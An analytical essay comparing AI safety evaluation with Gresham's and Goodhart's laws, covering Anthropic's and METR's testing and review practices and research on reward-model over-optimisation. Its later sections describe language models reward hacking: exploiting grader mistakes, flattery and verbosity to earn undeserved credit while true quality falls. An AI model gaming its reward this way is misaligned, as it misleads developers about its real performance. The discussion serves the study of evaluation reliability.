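The experts' view seems to have carried extra weight in the decision. In one automated test on predicting what biological sequences do, the model's average score beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns the design of novel weapons. It cited flaws of the sort that experts notice, such as over-engineered plans and a poor sense of what is feasible. But few experts were involved, and only two assessed chemical weapons. For a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic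 called the same judgement "much less clear".

Uplift trials have also influenced what Anthropic sells. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei attributes the company's strong biological safeguards partly to worrying results in such trials, and lists the safeguards among the measures that lost it business. He was defending his company, but the safeguards do block some harmless requests from paying customers.

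Developers rarely publish what their safety evidence costs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test of designing RNA sequences in which people had two to three hours and the model had up to a million tokens. A million tokens cost $50 at the public price. If a specialist costs $200 an hour, each human attempt costs $400 to $600.

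Outside review takes far longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one METR assessment occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. For Anthropic, the review mainly takes up employees' time and risks exposing its secrets to a competitor.

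### Claude Opus 4.6 outgrows its tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its framework required stricter precautions, called AI Safety Level 4, for any model that could do the whole job of a junior engineer at the company. To rule out this ability, Anthropic used automated tests that any model with it should pass. A model that failed them was evidently not capable enough to need the precautions.

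A test can no longer show that a model is below a threshold once most models below it pass too. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has reached the threshold. A model that has reached it would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a model below it would pass 20% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance drops to about 0.1%. Now suppose models below the threshold have improved and pass 95% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance is still about 10%, so Anthropic has learned almost nothing from the test.

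Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so those tests no longer helped rule out that level of autonomy. In one test, the model, with an experimental scaffold, made a program run 427 times as fast, above the threshold of 100. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and each answer counted for about six percentage points. If a tenth of all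 staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of it automating a whole field of research. That evidence came too late to inform the release decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also agreed with the decision but complained that the system behind it had broken down and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes". He thought other developers' systems were worse.

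The saturated tests would still have counted under a rule that gave each test a fixed weight. Anthropic was free to disregard them and did, just as a shopkeeper refuses a bad coin when no law makes him take it. But that freedom also meant it didn't have to gather better evidence. It could have given the model and several new recruits the same month of research work and compared the results. Instead it chose a questionnaire, which probably cost less than the tests it replaced.

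Developers can also use their discretion to discount unwelcome results. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but also to run a trial with real people, which would cost more.

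Relying on cheap automated tests can still be sensible. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 could not automate AI research because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers, and METR's testing supported that judgment. If the automated tests rank the two models correctly, repeating METR's testing on Sonnet 5 would add little. The automated tests can then substitute for it, as a banknote could substitute for coin when a shopkeeper could exchange it.

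### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's outside reviews became more common as models improved, which is the opposite of what we would expect if time pressure were crowding out evidence that takes more work to produce. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example, based on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared. METR's *Updates* page lists eight more reviews, evaluations and stress tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems between March and early November 2026. Two of the stress tests took three weeks each.

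Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It explained that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the information and report their conclusions. The team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

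| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
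| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. Anthropic and OpenAI had both tried to keep more control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). In September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. In the negotiations, the companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that, to judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect.

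In its eleven-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that they are relying on its judgement for conclusions they cannot fully check.

### What "low" risk means

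In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would suggest.

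The word "low" is like the face value of a coin, since it can be the same for models that earn it for different reasons. One model may be well aligned and another too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the second reason no longer holds when the next model is more capable. Taking Anthropic's rating at face value would have been right for the models of July 2026, at least on METR's best guess, but might be badly wrong for their successors.

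METR had similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion on Opus 4.6 but found the evidence for it inadequate. Two sound ratings in a row are little evidence that Anthropic's process is reliable. Any process that produces the answer "low", even asking 16 colleagues, will be right as long as the risk really is low.

The same risk report included a figure that outsiders could not properly discount. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

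METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself was less sure of the low risk rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

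Even a House of Commons committee has had trouble seeing the evidence. Its chair, Byrne (2026), writes in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic declined to share the unredacted assessment because the contents could help other developers. He asked again on 4 December, this time for a confidential copy.

### Releases that do not wait

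Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. He knows Anthropic from working there and was about to join METR. But his argument is about incentives, and does not show that any particular test was shortened or dropped.

The dates are better evidence of a milder problem, which is that outside assessments can finish too late to influence the upcoming release, though they can still influence later ones. METR began its eleven-week assessment on 12 August, and Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 less than three weeks later, on 1 September. METR's two reviews of the August risk report appeared more than nine and almost twelve weeks after the report.

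Quicker outside tests do finish before release. METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic says that external evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. But Anthropic ran most of the model's evaluations itself. The model's system card has a section on external testing for autonomy but none for chemical and biological weapons, even though Anthropic was uncertain about the novel-weapons threshold.

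Time pressure can therefore displace costly evidence even without a fixed exchange rate. In the fixed-weight model, a high enough premium on the costly signal usually brings it back into use. But a premium doesn't help if a review will finish two months after the launch, because the developer must still either postpone the launch or go ahead without the review.

Whether a developer should postpone a release for a safety review depends on who would suffer if something went wrong. Suppose each week of delay costs the developer $10 million and costs nobody else anything. An eleven-week review then costs $110 million. If the review has a 5% chance of preventing a failure that would do $4 billion of damage, it is worth $200 million to society. But if the developer would bear only $1 billion of that damage, the review is worth $50 million to the developer, which is less than the cost of the delay,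 so it will launch without waiting.

Leaving the longer reviews until after release saves time at other people's risk, much as producers spend too little on good public tests. This is not Gresham's law, because nobody made Anthropic treat weak evidence about Opus 4.6 as equal to strong evidence, and METR was free to reject the survey and did. The public is closer to the position of the Tudor shopkeeper, since it sees a rating of "low" without most of the evidence and cannot decline the risk. But the reviews were delayed by the release schedule, not by the public's acceptance of the rating.

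## How optimising a signal differs from holding money

Spending a shilling does not change how much silver it contains. In the fixed-weight model, the real worth of a point, *v*, likewise stayed constant however long a developer trained on the signal. In practice a point usually loses worth during training, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns points, including behaviour the developer did not intend. Over-optimisation means continuing to train on an imperfect signal after progress towards the real aim has stopped.

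### A reward that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. This let them optimise against a small model's scores and check the result against the large model's score, which they treated as the truth.

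The simplest form of optimisation they tested is best-of-*n* selection. The language model writes *n* answers, and the software keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. No parameters change, but a larger *n* moves the selected answers further from what the model would usually write. This divergence equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* for its square root, the true score followed the curve

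*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* sets how fast optimisation helps at first and *β* how soon it starts to hurt. The slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the true score climbs to 2.5 at *d* = 5, drops to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and reaches zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that the developer would have done better to leave the model alone.

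Those values are only illustrative, since reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2, so a decline within that range means *β* was larger relative to *α* than in this example. They chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it at 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of *d* where it peaks. Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the decline milder.

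Luck explains part of the gap between reward and quality. Suppose the reward is true quality plus random error, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Answers that score 2 then have an average quality of only 1, because selecting for high reward favours lucky errors as much as quality. This makes the reward overstate progress, but it cannot make quality decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

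In Fisher's account of bimetallism, displacement tends to slow itself down, but over-optimisation does not. The more a model is trained on a cheap signal, the less each further point on that signal is worth. The signal's weight in the reward stays the same, so a weight that was right at the start of training can be wrong by the end.

### What later work has changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to these methods as to reinforcement learning. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

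Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

*σ* √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *σ* is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *K* the divergence from the starting model, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Taking *p* as one half for simplicity, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7*σ*, and a million allow 5.3*σ*. A thousand times as much data thus raises the ceiling by about 41%.

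The formula also suggests that a developer with few comparisons should stop training early, because divergence beyond roughly ln(*pM*) cannot raise the ceiling. But the theorem explains the ceiling better than the decline, because extra divergence would be useless but harmless if the reward model made correct inferences from its data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. For the smallest of their three trained reward models, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and plain ln *M* explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger models. With either fit, returns to further data diminish steeply.

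Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with language models as graders. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, both marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both graders' scores rose at first, but the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

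A stricter grader would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone cannot explain why one score fell as the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger grader's errors might have changed as the answers changed. They also found that the trained model's answers had become less varied and more like templates, which supports their reading.

### Clipping

Coins can also get worse because people accept them at face value. England's older silver coins were hammered by hand and had irregular edges, so someone could cut silver from a shilling and still spend it as a shilling. According to *Reappraising Locke's case against "raising the coin"* (Kleer, 2001), a typical bag of silver paid in taxes was 16% under its legal weight when England went to war with France in 1689, and 50% under by mid-1695. Counterfeiters did far less damage. In the Newton Project's *An Account of the Debaseing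 the Hammerd Silver-Mony by Clipping*, coarser metal accounts for a loss of 14,853 pounds in 805,713 pounds of clipped money, or 1.8%.

In this comparison, the answers are coins and the reward model is a shopkeeper who counts coins without weighing them, so a clipped shilling passes at full value. Training tends to remove whatever the reward model does not measure, if leaving it out makes a high score easier to get. For example, an answer that opens with a tidy bulleted summary may satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" regardless of what the rest contains.

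The parallel holds for the direction of the change but not its extent. A clipped coin always contains some silver, whereas the curve for best-of-*n* continues below zero, where answers are worse than those the developer started with. The clipper also keeps the silver he removes, but nobody gains the quality an answer loses.

People who used money could detect the coins' decline in weight by weighing them, although they took a long time to act on it. Kleer reports that gold guineas, which normally cost about 21.5 shillings, began to rise in price only in November 1694, amid rumours that Parliament would stop recognising clipped silver. By June they cost 30 shillings. If shillings had passed purely by weight, their decline from 16% to 50% underweight would have raised the price of a guinea to roughly 36 shillings. A developer has no comparable instrument for measuring quality and has to rely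 on a more expensive judge who also makes mistakes.

England's mint had tried to prevent clipping since 1662 by striking coins by machine, with marked edges that showed any cut, but criminals forged those coins instead. Yang and colleagues similarly tried to improve their grader by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut could earn a reward every time. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

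Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria reward the same shortcut and the software drops each with probability one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit raises that to one time in two, and doing so improved the results further.

Gresham's law also leaves out the effect of clipping on good coins. Selgin points out that in eighteenth-century Britain, people clipped undervalued silver coins until the metal in them was worth no more than their face value. Such coins could stay in circulation because nobody had a reason to hoard them. Similarly, if a developer keeps a costly signal in use by putting it into the training reward, training may degrade it until it is no more informative than the cheap one.

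### Hoards and held-out tests

Hoarding takes good coins out of use without harming them. Mundell cites Sture Bolin's study of 150 Roman hoards containing more than 82,000 silver denarii, many of them minted under the Republic, before a long series of emperors reduced the coin's silver content. The owners had kept the better coins and spent the worse ones, as Gresham's law predicts.

Some of the most valuable uses of a costly test are outside training. The stronger grader in *Rubric Dropout* could detect the decline because its scores did not affect the reward. If training had used them, the model might have learned to satisfy that grader too. In the fixed-weight model, a costly signal is displaced when it disappears from the training reward, but this does harm only if the developer also stops using the signal to make decisions.

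When a developer uses a test to pick the best of many versions of a model, the winner's score is partly luck, even if the test was kept out of training. This happens on Chatbot Arena. If 50 versions all have a true accuracy of 60%, the best will score about 65% on a secret test with 500 questions. *Rubric Dropout* compares peak scores over about 30 checks by the same grader, so those peaks are probably slightly too high as well. To get an unbiased score for the chosen version, a developer needs another test.

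Tests can also become unreliable without anyone using them to choose a model, because their questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites an experiment in which some commercial models could guess wrong answer options that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. It also cites a review of 55 studies that found no method that reliably detects every type of such contamination. A developer may therefore not know that a test has become unreliable. By contrast, a denarius buried for eighteen centuries still contains its silver, and whoever finds it can weigh it.

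Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI can never match human intelligence, so they have a motive to doubt high scores. One of their comparisons shows how hard it is to measure benchmark wear. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when Pro was released. Landgrebe and Smith attribute part of this gap to contamination but concede that the newer tasks were also longer and harder. To separate the two causes, researchers would need new tasks as difficult as the old ones.

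### Who can tell good from bad?

Gresham's law requires a payer who can tell the coins apart, because otherwise he can't choose to spend the worn coin and keep the new one. The person being paid may also know the difference, but has to accept either coin.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which only the seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon". Because buyers cannot tell, good and bad cars sell at the same price, and owners of good cars prefer to keep them. Akerlof says this is a modified form of Gresham's law, but he calls the analogy "instructive, but not complete", because with money both buyer and seller can presumably tell good from bad.

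The outcome can also be worse than under Gresham's law, where bad coins go on circulating after the good ones have gone. Akerlof imagines cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so a sale could benefit both. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality up to 1. Their average quality is 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 on average to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, and average quality falls to 0.375. Buyers would overpay at any price, so nobody trades.

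Gresham's law only operates when people can tell good coins from bad. Training can displace correct answers with merely plausible ones even if the reward model can't distinguish them and the language model doesn't represent the difference, because it favours whichever answers score higher. This displacement can also go unnoticed, because nobody is setting the correct answers aside as merchants do with good coins.

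People can hoard good coins, but a language model cannot set good answers aside during training. When the rewards favour something else, good answers become less probable, and they may become so rare that training cannot reinforce them. Weighting the rewards better will not necessarily restore a lost skill, whereas hoarded gold still had all its metal when it returned to circulation in the United States in 1879. The developer can keep earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI went back to one when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

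Akerlof's account of the used-car market fits published scores better than it fits training, because a developer knows how many variants it tested privately and its readers do not. Suppose half of all developers publish the best result from 27 identical copies, which adds about 13 points, and the other half enter a single copy. A reader who knows this but cannot tell which developers did it should subtract 6.5 points from every score. The honest developers then look 6.5 points worse than they are, and the others look 6.5 points better. Sellers of good cars can respond to being undervalued by leaving the market, but an honest developer can also start testing 27 copies.

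Akerlof saw an opportunity for merchants who could recognise quality and guarantee it, provided buyers trusted them. Independent evaluators could do the same for AI models, but they would need to see how the developer produced its scores as well as the scores.

### Is there a limit?

In Hume's kingdom, the demand for money is fixed, which limits how much metal a given amount of paper can displace. Evaluation signals have no comparable fixed total, so a team can drop every expert review after adding a single automatic test.

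Some rewards have a maximum, which is a different kind of limit, because a reward has little further influence once nearly every answer earns it. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with equal weights, though, accuracy had already fallen badly by then. The score from a learned reward model need not have a maximum. Gao and colleagues found that this score eventually rose roughly in proportion to *d*, even as true quality declined.

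Mundell quotes John Stuart Mill on a similar turning point in the use of paper money. Mill thought that replacing metal with paper was a national gain, but that issuing any more paper after the metal had gone was a form of robbery, since it only raised prices. A cheap grader's score that climbs to 72% while the stronger grader's score falls resembles this inflation. However, a government can see when the metal has gone, whereas a developer who looks only at the cheap score sees steady improvement both before and after the stronger grader's score peaks.

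Developers can limit optimisation by penalising divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve answers at a given level of divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. The right limit is also hard to know in advance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method without this penalty. Divergence grew in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but similar divergence in a 2.8-billion-parameter model came with severe over-optimisation. A single limit on divergence would therefore have either restricted the first two models unnecessarily or failed to prevent over-optimisation in the third.

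The team that chooses the measurements is limited by time and money, but these limits do not guarantee that it will use any costly signals. In Hume's arithmetic, a government that issues too little paper has to leave some gold in circulation, whereas a team with too few automatic tests can release the model anyway.

### When a cheap grader imitates an expert

The relative cost of two metals changes with mining and the mint's purchases, while that of two signals changes as language models get better at expert work, including grading. If a cheap grader gives the same verdicts as a physician, replacing the physician with it is ordinary substitution.

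By one measure, the best model graders agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with one another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares human verdicts on medical and scientific answers with those of a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts.

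The panel was too expensive to grade every answer during training, so Mahmoud and colleagues trained with cheaper graders and used the panel to check them. For criteria on which a model had just begun to receive credit, they counted how often all three panel members judged that it deserved none.

| Training grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
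|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The grader, GPT-4o-mini, had an agreement rate of 82.9%, and before training it gave undeserved credit in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved, because training had concentrated the model's progress on the grader's mistakes. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will perform as a reward, much as the weight of new shillings is a poor guide to the weight of clipped ones.

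The graders made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed that answers contained things they had left unsaid, and accepted statements that were on topic but did not make the required point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the other ways to exploit a model grader, and introduces a way to study them by planting known biases in a grader before training.

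Using a better grader helps considerably. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

But a better grader cannot make up for what a list of criteria leaves out. Strong judges preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original when they used the list, but preferred the original when they judged the answers without it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In this respect, even a perfect imitation of an expert who follows the list would be a poor substitute for one who can object to it. Gao and colleagues had warned that their experiment left out any mismatch between the raters' labels and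 what people really want.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a grader. They measured how closely a model's ordinary answers resembled those it writes when it can see the criteria. In all four training runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The measure may stop being informative if developers train on it.

### Goodhart's law and Gresham's law

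Gresham's law and Goodhart's law both began as observations about money. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Landgrebe and Smith credit the familiar wording of his law to Marilyn Strathern, while Gao and colleagues trace the modern version to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

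Goodhart's law describes how a single measure becomes a worse guide to quality as it is optimised, as happened when Gao and colleagues trained on one reward. Gresham's law concerns the choice between measures, and it can apply even if none of them gets worse. Yuan and colleagues' model lost accuracy when its rewards were weighted equally, although the format reward still measured format and the length reward still measured length.

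The two processes can also reinforce each other. In the fixed-weight model's example of thrift, the same effort yielded a value of 100 on the cheap signal and 75 on the costly one, so the developer was right to favour the cheap one. If over-optimisation halves the value of a point on the cheap signal, the same effort yields only 50 there, and the developer would do better with the costly signal. Thrift has then become harmful displacement through Goodhart's law, even though the weights and the costs of scoring have not changed.

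A developer can counter decay by collecting fresh human judgements and training a new reward model, but this does not correct a bad set of weights. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *βd* ln *k* to the true score, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test. If *β* is 0.1 and *d* is 10, four rounds would add about 1.4.

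The recoinage that England began in 1696 replaced clipped silver with coins of full weight, but it left merchants with a reason to export them. The government valued gold at 15.5 times its weight in silver, when the ratio in Holland was 15. Silver was therefore worth more abroad, and merchants exported most of the new coins. Mundell also blames the Bank of England's new notes, which displaced some of the coinage.
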